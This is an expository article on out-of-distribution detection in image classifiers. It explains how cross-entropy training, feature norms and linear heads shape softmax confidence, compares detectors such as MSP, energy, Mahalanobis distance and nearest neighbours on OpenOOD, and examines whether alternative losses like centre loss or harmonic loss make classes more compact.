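# Cross-entropy training and out-of-distribution detection: what the features of overconfident classifiers show

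## Classifiers, features and out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input comes from a different distribution than a model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). Most research on OOD detection concerns image classifiers. A network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle can only choose among those ten classes, even when given a photograph of a mountain. A useful system would flag the mountain instead of calling it a ship with 99% confidence. This matters most where a confident wrong answer can cause harm, as in medical diagnosis or driving. Nearly all the classifiers in this research learned by minimising cross-entropy loss.

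### From an image to a confidence

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and horse, receives a photograph of a cat. Layer by layer, the network turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the activations of its last hidden layer. This list is the feature vector z, a point in a space with one dimension per unit in that layer. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network that many of the experiments use, has 512 such units.

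The final layer is linear. It holds a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c for each class c, and from these it computes a score for the class, the logit:

s_c = w_c · z + b_c

A dot product depends on the length of z and on its angle to w_c, so the position of the feature vector settles the logits. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

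Suppose the logits for cat, dog and horse are 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts "cat", and its softmax confidence is the largest probability, 0.844.

Cross-entropy is minus the log of the probability that the correct class received:

L = −log p_y

where y is the correct label. For the cat the loss is −log 0.844, or 0.17. Had the same photograph carried the label "dog", it would have been 2.17. Training adjusts the weights of every layer to lower the average of this number over the training images.

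Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 9, 7 and 6 yield the same three probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, and therefore the same loss. The loss never quite reaches zero, so it can keep falling after the classifier has the right answer. Doubling logits of 4, 2 and 1 to 8, 4 and 2 lowers it from 0.17 to 0.02. The loss has no term for the distance between an example's feature vector and those of other examples in its class, although training may still pull them together, up to the extreme that researchers call neural collapse.

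Since the probabilities must sum to one over the known classes, an image of something else entirely still gets a full set of them.

### A score and a threshold

An OOD detector consists of a score S(x) for each input x and a threshold λ. If higher scores mean "more like the training data", the detector accepts x as ID when S(x) ≥ λ and flags it as OOD otherwise. The simplest choice for S is the softmax confidence, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP) when used this way. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

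Two metrics are usually used to measure how well a score separates OOD from ID inputs. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

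A toy example illustrates both metrics. Of twenty ID images, an MSP detector scores sixteen at 0.99, three at 0.75 and one at 0.45. It scores four OOD images at 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. The OOD image at 0.40 scores below all twenty ID images, those at 0.50 and 0.60 score below nineteen each, and the one at 0.80 scores below sixteen. The detector therefore orders 74 of the 80 ID-OOD pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 92.5%. Accepting 95% of the ID images, or nineteen of the twenty, requires a threshold of 0.75. At that threshold the detector also accepts one of the four OOD images, so FPR95 is 25%. If that image scored 0.999 instead of 0.80, AUROC would drop to 72.5%, but FPR95 would still be 25%.

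AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can be useless as a probability and still work as a detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, but its confidence on real digits was mostly higher, so MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 90%.

### What the detectors read

Post-hoc detectors compute their score from an already trained network without changing its weights. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, sort 21 of them by the information they use. The largest groups use the network's outputs, the features of its last hidden layer, or both.

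Entropy, −Σ_c p_c log p_c, is closely related to MSP. It is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread evenly across the classes. Both scores depend only on the softmax probabilities, so they are the same for logits of 4, 2 and 1 as for logits of 9, 7 and 6.

The energy score can. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

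E = −log Σ_j exp(s_j)

with lower energy for inputs that look more like the training data. The first set of logits has an energy of −4.17 and the second −9.17. Log MSP equals E plus the largest logit, and Liu and colleagues argue that adding the largest logit cancels useful information, since ID inputs tend to have both lower energy and a higher top logit. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave an image from its own test set a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD datasets, energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC moved only from 90.9% to 91.9%, so the size of the improvement depends a good deal on which measure one quotes.

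ODIN came after MSP and before energy, and was the leading detector for some years. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced it in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant (the temperature, often 1,000) before softmax and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. This shift tends to raise the score of ID images more than that of OOD images. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and cropped TinyImageNet pictures as OOD inputs, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

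Distance-based detectors skip the final layer and look at z itself. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean feature vector μ_c of every class and one covariance matrix C shared by all classes. Their score is the negative Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

M(x) = max_c −(z − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

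The covariance matrix rescales space so that a step in a direction where features normally vary a lot counts for less than an equally long step in a direction where they hardly vary. This amounts to modelling every class as a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) found that the features failed a statistical test for normality, so they dropped the Gaussian assumption. Their detector scales every feature vector to length one and measures the distance from the test image to its k-th nearest training image, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. They found that nearest-neighbour distance on an ordinary classifier works poorly without this scaling.

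Detectors that use only the logits can disagree with detectors that use the features because the final layer discards information. With 512 features and ten classes, it maps 512 dimensions to ten, so z can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. If the features of an OOD image differ from those of an in-distribution image only along these directions, both images get the same MSP, entropy and energy scores, and only a detector that uses the features could distinguish them.

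### The OpenOOD benchmark

Early papers each chose their own networks, OOD datasets and tuning images, so their results are hard to compare. Liang and colleagues, for instance, tuned ODIN separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images held out from that dataset. The OpenOOD benchmark was built to remove such differences. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes its current form, fixes the data splits, takes the OOD images for tuning and testing from separate categories, and deletes test images whose content overlaps with the ID classes. For the smaller datasets, it also specifies training a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with a set learning rate and weight decay, in three independent runs. On ImageNet-1K, it applies post-hoc detectors to publicly available networks.

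Each ID dataset is paired with near-OOD datasets, whose inputs closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD datasets, whose inputs clearly differ from them. The first edition, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD images as differing from ID images only in semantic content, and far-OOD images as also having an obviously different style.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small photographs) | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST and SVHN (digits), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
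| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | same as for CIFAR-10 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD datasets into near and far groups by how difficult they were for the detectors, because with a thousand ID classes it is hard to say which images are semantically "near". Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly because of how the groups were defined. On CIFAR-100, where the groups are based on image content, MSP does slightly worse on the far group (77.8%) than on the near one (80.3%).

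FPR95 also depends on which class is treated as positive. Zhang and colleagues use OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags as OOD when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the toy case above, that would be 20% instead of 25%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

These are their AUROCs, in per cent, for the detectors described so far, all applied to networks trained with cross-entropy:

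| Detector | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet-1K, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 / 89.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 / 93.0 | 71.1 / 90.2 |

ODIN beat MSP by a wide margin in 2017 but scores below it on CIFAR-10 in the later test by Zhang and colleagues. The network, the tuning images and the OOD datasets all changed between the two tests, so the reversal has no single obvious cause, though Zhang and colleagues excluded resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet because visible artefacts made them trivial to detect. Entropy performs much like MSP. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) used entropy on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with cross-entropy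 and got 88.2% on near-OOD data and 91.0% on far-OOD data.

On ImageNet-1K, the detectors in the last two rows of the table both use the last hidden layer of the same network. On near-OOD images, one is barely better than guessing, while the other reaches 71%. A poor result from one distance rule is therefore weak evidence that the features fail to separate ID from OOD inputs.

### Calibration, errors and unfamiliar inputs

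"Overconfident" can mean several things, and a fix for one need not help with another.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy on ID data, so that it gets 80% of the ID images with 80% confidence right. The standard way to improve calibration, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out ID images. With two classes, this cannot change MSP's AUROC because the images keep their order. With more classes, the order can shift slightly. Zhang and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised MSP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 0.1 points for near-OOD and 0.2 for far-OOD, and on ImageNet-1K by 1.1 and 2.3. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) illustrates the difference between calibration and OOD detection with four made-up inputs, two ID at confidences of 0.90 and 0.95 and two OOD at 0.80 and 0.85.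 The AUROC is perfect, but the confidence on the OOD inputs is far too high.

Recognising misclassified ID inputs is a separate task from OOD detection, and Hendrycks and Gimpel reported the two in separate tables. On CIFAR-10, MSP separated correct predictions from errors with an AUROC of 93%, and ID images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. The classifier's mean confidence was 80% on its own errors and 72% on the scenes, so a threshold strict enough to reject most of the errors would also reject many of the scenes. However, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that even a perfect OOD detector would accept every misclassified ID image. Calibration does not reliably help to detect these errors either. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) cites earlier work in which it made little difference, although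 one of the detectors in the paper's own ImageNet tests improved a lot with calibration.

Krumpl and colleagues separate the tasks by reporting one AUROC for OOD inputs against correctly classified ID inputs and another for OOD inputs against misclassified ones. A detector that does well only on the first may be detecting doubtful predictions in general. Such reporting is still not routine. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) criticizes evaluations for mostly treating ID errors and OOD inputs separately, when a deployed system meets both at once. A more accurate classifier is also not necessarily better at OOD detection. Across 56 ResNet-50 networks with different training recipes, Krumpl and colleagues found that average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the standard network's 76% and then fell slightly.

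Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier can be uncertain about an ordinary ID image, such as a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog, and an image can lie far from the training features without being OOD. They conclude that some errors are irreducible for any detector that relies on a classifier's uncertainty or on distance in its feature space. If they are right, no better loss could remove those errors, but it remains open whether cross-entropy itself makes OOD inputs hard to detect, and what the features of networks trained with it show.

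## How softmax confidence depends on where a feature vector lies

Written with two lengths and an angle, the logit of class c is

s_c = ||w_c|| ||z|| cos θ_c + b_c

Here ||z|| is the feature norm, the length of the feature vector z, and θ_c is the angle between z and the weight vector of class c. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) looked at the final layers of several trained networks and found small biases and weight vectors of similar length. In such a network, softmax confidence depends almost entirely on the length and direction of z.

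### Length and direction

Set the biases to zero and suppose class 1 has the highest logit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(s_1) gives

p_1 = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠1} exp(−||z|| g_j)), where g_j = ||w_1|| cos θ_1 − ||w_j|| cos θ_j

Each g_j depends only on the direction of z and is positive because class 1 has the largest logit. Lengthening z therefore shrinks each term of the sum and raises the confidence. At z = 0, each of the K classes has probability 1/K, and the confidence approaches 1 as the norm of z grows without limit.

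The feature norm thus acts as an inverse temperature. Doubling ||z|| has the same effect as temperature scaling with T = 1/2. But unlike the temperature, the norm differs from image to image, so it can change which of two images gets the higher confidence.

Take three classes whose weight vectors have length one and lie in a plane, 120° apart. This is the smallest interesting case of a simplex ETF, the arrangement of K equal-length vectors in which every pair has cosine −1/(K−1), and Pearce and colleagues found the weights of trained networks fairly close to it. For a feature vector in the same plane, the softmax confidence is:

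| Angle from the nearest weight vector | Norm 1 | Norm 3 | Norm 6 | Norm 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (aligned with a class) | 0.69 | 0.978 | 0.9998 | 1.0000 |
| 40° | 0.58 | 0.851 | 0.972 | 0.999 |
| 60° (on the boundary between two classes) | 0.45 | 0.497 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Suppose the training features of a class lie close to its weight vector and have a norm of about 3, which gives a typical training image a softmax confidence of 0.978. An OOD image whose features point 40° away from that vector reaches the same confidence at a norm of only 6.4. At a norm of 12 its confidence is 0.999, so its MSP score marks it as more in-distribution than the typical training image. A large enough norm gives high confidence in every direction except exactly along a decision boundary.

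At a fixed norm, turning a feature vector away from the nearest weight vector lowers the confidence in this example. Pearce and colleagues prove this for two and three evenly spread classes, and for many classes by treating the weight vectors as perpendicular. It can fail when the weight vectors are unevenly spread, as in their counterexample with weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). A feature vector at (1, 0) points in the same direction as the third class's weight vector and gets a confidence of 0.665. A feature vector of almost the same length at (0.9, −0.44) is 26° away from that direction but gets 0.700, because the turn lowers the first class's logit more than the third's.

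The length of a feature vector z affects the confidence only through its component in the directions that the final layer uses. If z has norm 6 but tilts 60° out of the plane, directly above a class's weight vector, its logits are half what they would be if it were aligned with that weight vector. The confidence is then 0.978, the same as for an aligned vector of norm 3.

### Class regions without an outer edge

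A linear head assigns z to class c wherever

(w_c − w_j) · z + b_c − b_j > 0 for every other class j

Each of these conditions restricts the feature vector z to one side of a flat surface in feature space. If the biases are zero, all the surfaces pass through the origin and the region is a cone, so if it contains z, it also contains 2z and 1,000z.

Biases shift the decision surfaces, and in a low-dimensional space the shifted surfaces can enclose a region, as three lines can enclose a triangle. Enclosing a region takes at least one more surface than there are dimensions. With ten classes and 512 features, only nine surfaces border any one class, so every class region extends to infinity. If the weight vectors also have equal lengths, each region contains all points far enough along the ray in the direction of its own weight vector, and the confidence tends to 1 along that ray.

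The claim that cross-entropy leaves classes unbounded is therefore correct about the regions the head assigns to classes. But the training features of a class need not spread out to fill its region, and can form a tiny cluster inside an infinite cone.

### Why the logits keep growing

For a training example with label y, the cross-entropy can be written in terms of the gaps between logits:

L = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−(s_y − s_j)))

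When the classifier gets an example right, the correct class has the largest logit, so multiplying all logits by a number above 1 widens its lead over the other classes and lowers the loss. Once a network classifies its whole training set correctly, scaling up the logits always lowers the training loss, so no finite set of weights minimises it.

In *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a single cross-entropy layer without biases on two points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), one per class. The length of the weights kept increasing for as long as training went on. It also kept increasing in a second case, with five classes of one point each, which the layer could not fit because one point lay at the origin, where every logit is zero whatever the weights.

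Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, stops this growth. In the two-point case, with a penalty of 0.0005 times the sum of the squared weights, the total loss is lowest when each weight vector has length 2.27 and the confidence is 0.998. With a tenth of that penalty, the length is 2.99 and the confidence is 0.9998. The confidence of a fully trained classifier on its own training data therefore depends a good deal on the regularisation and on when training stopped. In a deep network, either the weight vectors or the feature norm can grow, because the loss depends only on their product. LogitNorm, a variant of cross-entropy, fixes the length of the logit vector during training, so this growth no longer lowers the loss.

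Growth of this kind also affects OOD inputs. Doubling the weight vectors in the three-class example replaces each confidence at norm 3 or norm 6 with the one in the next column, so a misaligned feature vector at norm 6 goes from 0.972 to 0.999. But a uniform rescaling is temperature scaling in reverse, so it inflates the confidence on OOD inputs and has little effect on how well MSP separates them from ID inputs. The growth damages detection only if it changes the features unevenly, lengthening or turning those of OOD inputs relative to those of ID inputs.

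### ReLU networks far from the data

So far we have let the feature vector lie anywhere, but whether any input produces a distant one depends on the rest of the network. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that almost every direction in input space contains inputs that do. ReLU activations keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The theorem covers networks that use them, including those with convolutions, residual connections and pooling.

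Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside region r the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

f(x) = V_r x + a_r

Multiplying any input x by a growing factor α moves it along a ray. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot return to one it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V_r. Each logit is then a straight line in α, and the one with the largest slope increases relative to the others at a constant rate, so the probability of its class tends to 1.

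The theorem requires that no region have two identical rows in V_r, because the logits of two classes with the same row would stay a constant distance apart. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it. The theorem also holds only for "almost any" x, which excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the steepest line. Temperature scaling does not change the result, because dividing the logits by a constant makes the lines shallower but they still diverge.

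Nothing in the proof depends on the loss. Any ReLU network that meets the conditions becomes arbitrarily confident, whatever objective produced its weights. Hein and colleagues also prove the opposite result for radial basis function (RBF) networks, even when cross-entropy trains them. An RBF network builds its logits from bumps centred on the training points:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ ||x − x_l||²)

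Far from every training point, all the bumps are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each class gets a probability of about 1/K. The theorem also gives the distance at which this happens. Let A be the largest total difference between the coefficients α_kl of any two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, an input more than 2.2 units from every training point gets a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 for each class. Classifiers trained with the same loss can therefore be confident or uncertain far from the data, depending on whether their logits grow or fade with distance. This is the best theoretical reason to attribute unlimited confidence at infinity to the architecture, and at most its scale to cross-entropy.

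Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by scaling up images of uniform noise until a standard classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN.

These scaled images are not valid images, since pixel values have a maximum. The paper notes that the theorem does not directly apply to a bounded input space. Pearce and colleagues also question whether a handwritten digit with brighter pixels should count as OOD, although magnifying a training point is the most obvious way to make an outlier in a two-dimensional plot. They use "far from the training data" only for unfamiliar image datasets with ordinary pixel values.

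Limiting pixels to the valid range does not entirely remove the problem. When Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise to that range, the standard classifiers still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images for all four training sets. At a factor of 8.1, though, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to their maximum, so most of these images are nearly white. The same CIFAR-10 classifier was less confident on photographs, with a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers from SVHN and 0.76 on CIFAR-100. The last two figures are high for images from none of the ten classes, but well below the theorem's limit.

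A further experiment in the paper suggests that detection depends only partly on these remote regions. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise images, including noise optimised to raise its confidence. Mean confidence on plain noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10. MSP's AUROC rose from 85.0% to 98.1% on the house numbers of SVHN, but went from 85.6% to 85.2% on CIFAR-100, whose images resemble the training classes. The effect in the theorem also remained, since noise scaled by a median factor of 45 still reached 99.9% confidence.

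### Uncertainty taught only near the data

If generic noise is too far from the training data, one could instead train the network to be uncertain just outside that data and hope that the uncertainty extends outwards. An earlier method, the confident classifier, does this by minimising cross-entropy on the training data plus a term that pushes the output towards equal probabilities on synthetic OOD points. A generative network places these points around the edges of the training data.

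Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on two-dimensional data. The two classes were round Gaussian distributions centred on (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and any point more than three standard deviations from both centres counted as OOD. The training data also included OOD points close to the two classes. They then tested the network across a square from −50 to 50 on both axes, and it made highly confident predictions at many points far from the data.

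The theorem of Hein and colleagues explains why a classifier that is uncertain near a cloud of points can still become confident further out. Uncertainty near the cloud requires the logits to be about equal there, but it doesn't constrain their slopes beyond it. Unless the steepest slopes are equal in every region that stretches to infinity, one class's logit eventually outgrows the others in some region, and confidence rises again.

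Two changes avoided the failure in the same experiments. One was to draw the OOD training points from the whole square, which made the network uncertain throughout it. The other was to keep the nearby points but label them as a separate "reject" class. The network then assigned the far points to that class, presumably because its logit had the steepest slope in the outer regions. Vernekar and colleagues could not guarantee this outcome, and it requires OOD points all the way around the data. Their generative network did not surround the data with such points even in two dimensions, so the remedy is doubtful for images. Their result shows that low confidence in a band around the data is not enough to bound a class.

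### Heads based on distance

Replacing the dot product with a distance may bound the classes, depending on the exact formula. Each class gets a prototype c_k, a point in feature space, and its logit falls as z moves away from that point.

The squared distance changes nothing essential. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), which introduced a method for learning new classes from a handful of examples, expands it as

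−||z − c_k||² = −z·z + 2c_k·z − c_k·c_k

The term −z·z is the only one that could have indicated how far away z is, but it is the same for all classes, so softmax cancels it. The remaining terms form a linear head with weight vector 2c_k and bias −c_k·c_k.

If the logits are negative plain distances, −||z − c_k||, no term cancels in the softmax. Take prototypes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The distances to them are 4 and 6 from (5, 0), and 49 and 51 from (50, 0). The logits differ by 2 in both cases, so the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. By the triangle inequality, a feature vector's distances to two prototypes cannot differ by more than the distance between those prototypes. At a class's own prototype, the difference reaches this limit for every other class, so no feature vector gets a higher confidence for that class than its prototype does.

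The plain distance puts a ceiling on confidence, but a distant point can still score as high as a prototype. The point (50, 0) and the prototype both score 0.88, so MSP cannot separate them. Confidence can also still grow during training, because moving the prototypes apart raises the ceiling, which is already 0.99995 at a separation of 10. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Macêdo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) uses the plain distance in its IsoMax loss, partly because the squared distance reduces to a linear model.

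For confidence to fall with distance, the probabilities have to depend on the ratios of the distances. The harmonic loss of Baek and colleagues does this by replacing softmax with

p_k = d_k^(−n) / Σ_j d_j^(−n)

where d_k is the distance to prototype k and n is a fixed exponent. Far from all the prototypes the distances are nearly equal, their ratios approach 1, and every class gets about 1/K. For the same two prototypes, the three rules compare as follows:

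| Head | Confidence at (1, 0) | At (5, 0) | At (50, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, or the equivalent linear head | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain distance | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Harmonic, n = 2 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

A larger exponent n keeps the harmonic head's confidence high at greater distances. With n = 20, confidence is still 0.9997 at (5, 0) and 0.69 at (50, 0). Baek and colleagues suggest setting n near the square root of the data's intrinsic dimension, so in a large feature space confidence might start to fall only well beyond the distances at which OOD features lie.

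With the harmonic rule, training also can't lower the loss just by scaling up the features and prototypes together, because this leaves every ratio of distances unchanged. The loss reaches zero when each training feature sits exactly on its prototype. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) extends the argument to a family of other distances and concludes that the "weight explosion" of softmax training cannot occur with them. These properties follow from the formula for the head, which doesn't determine where a trained network will put the features of an OOD image. If the network puts them on a prototype, the harmonic head is as confident as any other.

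### Where softmax and density scores flag an input

Pearce and colleagues describe the difference between confidence and familiarity using what they call the valid OOD region of a score. This is the part of feature space where feature vectors score as more OOD-like than, say, 95% of the training data. A detector with its threshold at that level flags any feature vector in this region.

With two classes and opposite weight vectors, MSP and entropy flag feature vectors in a slab around the decision boundary. A density score, like the Mahalanobis distance, instead flags feature vectors where training features are rare, which is everywhere outside the ellipsoids around the clusters.

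In a two-class example, the weight vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the training clusters are centred on (3, 0) and (−3, 0) with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. MSP flags any point whose first coordinate lies between −2.18 and 2.18. The density score flags any point more than 1.22 from both centres.

| Feature vector | Softmax confidence | MSP | Density score |
|---|---|---|---|
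| (0, 20), far away on the boundary | 0.50 | flags | flags |
| (2.1, 0), inner edge of a cluster | 0.985 | flags | accepts |
| (3, 0), centre of a cluster | 0.998 | accepts | accepts |
| (3, 6), beside a cluster | 0.998 | accepts | flags |
| (8, 0), beyond a cluster | 1.000 | accepts | flags |

The last two rows show extrapolation, which is high confidence at feature vectors outside the training clusters. The confidence at (3, 6) equals that at the cluster centre because the extra component is parallel to the boundary, and the confidence at (8, 0) is higher. The energy score also classifies both points as in-distribution, with energies of −3.0 and −8.0 against −3.0 at the centre. An OOD input whose features land on (3, 0) is a case of feature overlap, and no score that uses only z can flag it without also rejecting ordinary training images. Pearce and colleagues later use the difference between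 the two kinds of region to estimate how often each failure occurs in practice.

Shrinking the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1 in the same example, with everything else fixed, shows the effect of compactness alone. The slab that MSP flags widens from 2.18 to 2.84 on each side, so MSP now flags some OOD features between the classes that it used to accept. It still accepts the points (3, 6) and (8, 0). The circles that the density score accepts shrink from a radius of 1.22 to 0.24, and nearly the whole plane becomes valid OOD region. Tighter classes therefore help a softmax score only against features that fall between the clusters, but they help a density score in every direction, provided that the OOD features do not also contract towards the clusters.

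## The case that cross-entropy is the wrong training objective

Several research groups have argued that the training loss causes overconfidence on OOD inputs and that a different loss would reduce it. Most of them criticise "softmax loss", their term for the final linear layer, softmax and cross-entropy together. Some of their replacements keep cross-entropy and change only the linear layer.

The view combines three claims, and each could be true without the others:

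- **Cross-entropy does not demand compact classes.** Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, wrote that softmax loss only encourages separable features, and that recognising new faces takes more than that.
- **It leaves class regions unbounded.** Macêdo and colleagues argue that softmax loss gives a class no incentive to gather in a limited part of feature space, and that this explains confident predictions far from the training data.
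- **It makes the network divide every input among the known classes.** Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, trace overconfidence to outputs that must sum to one even for an unfamiliar image.

The claim about unbounded regions is true of a linear head, but Hein and colleagues' theorem on confidence far from the data holds for any loss, not just cross-entropy. The other two claims need closer examination.

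### How weakly the loss pulls a class together

With two classes, the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is the correct logit minus the other one. An example with a margin of 5 has a loss of 0.0067, and one with a margin of 20 has a loss of about 0.000000002. Both losses are so close to zero that bringing the two examples together would barely reduce the total loss.

The gradient leads to the same conclusion for any number of classes. Gradient descent pushes the feature vector z in the direction

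−∂L/∂z = Σ_{j≠y} p_j (w_y − w_j)

where p_j is the probability of the wrong class j. The push nearly vanishes once the classifier is confident, because every p_j is then close to zero. It also lies entirely in the span of the class weight vectors, so the loss doesn't push at all in the 502 or more directions that a ten-class final layer discards. Two cats can differ by any amount along those directions at no cost under the loss itself.

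Suppose the weight vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). In the first class, the feature vectors (2.5, 0) and (10, 0) have margins of 5 and 20, and (2.5, 7) also has a margin of 5. Cross-entropy pushes all three to the right, away from the decision boundary, wherever the class mean is. It pushes (2.5, 0) harder than (10, 0), so the gap between them shrinks, but very slowly. If gradient descent moved (2.5, 0) directly, with fixed weights and a step size of 0.1, raising its margin from 5 to 10 would take about 55,000 steps, and raising it from 5 to 20 would take about 1.2 billion. Macêdo and colleagues trained for 300 epochs, so the network saw each image 300 times.

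This argument covers only the loss. In a real network, gradient descent, usually with weight decay, changes weights that all the images share. Features can therefore contract in ways that the formula for a single z does not capture.

### Centre loss and its origin in face recognition

A face recognition system has to tell apart people who were not in its training set, so it can't use the classes of its final layer. It compares feature vectors instead, and treats two photographs as showing the same person if their vectors are close. In the example above, (2.5, 0) is 7.5 away from (10, 0), which is in the same class, but only 5 away from (−2.5, 0), which is in the other class. Comparing by distance therefore matches the wrong pair, even though the linear head classifies all three points correctly.

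This is why Wen and colleagues wanted features that are "not only separable but also discriminative", meaning compact within a class as well as distinct between classes. Their centre loss adds a penalty on the squared distance between each feature vector and a learned centre c for its class:

L = Σ_i −log p_{y_i} + (λ/2) Σ_i ||z_i − c_{y_i}||²

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. The extra push on z is λ(c_y − z), which grows with the distance from the centre and acts in every direction of feature space. With a centre at (6, 0) and λ = 0.01, the two terms push the example features as follows:

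| Feature vector | Margin | Push from cross-entropy | Push from the centre term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0) | 5 | (0.013, 0) | (0.035, 0) |
| (2.5, 7) | 5 | (0.013, 0) | (0.035, −0.07) |
| (10, 0) | 20 | (0.000000004, 0) | (−0.04, 0) |

Even at this small weight, the centre term dominates for examples the network already classifies well, and it is the only term that pulls (10, 0) back towards the rest of its class.

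The centre term can't be used alone, as *Incremental Class Learning using Variational Autoencoders with Similarity Learning* (2021) notes. A network could make it zero by mapping every image to a single point. *Contrastive-center loss for deep neural networks* (2017) raises the related objection that the term ignores the distances between classes. If a network halves all its features and centres and doubles the weights of its final layer, every logit stays the same and the centre term drops to a quarter, but the classes are no more compact relative to the distance between them. Weight decay on the final layer discourages this rescaling, but a lower centre loss doesn't by itself prove that the classes are more compact.

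The early evidence that softmax features are spread out came largely from plots. *Scalable Angular Discriminative Deep Metric Learning for Face Recognition* (2018) describes two networks trained on MNIST digits with only two units in the last hidden layer, so that the features could be plotted. The classes were separable, but features within each class varied a lot, especially in one of the networks. The paper connects this variation to softmax loss tending to make feature vectors longer.

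A two-dimensional feature layer probably exaggerates the effect. Ten weight vectors of length one, spaced evenly around a circle, are only 36° apart, so when a feature vector is aligned with its class's weight vector, the gap between that class's logit and the next highest is 0.19 per unit of feature length. With nine or more dimensions, the weight vectors can form a simplex ETF, and the gap is 1.11. A network with two features therefore needs feature vectors almost six times as long to get the same gap. We can infer little about a layer with 512 units from the long streaks in such plots.

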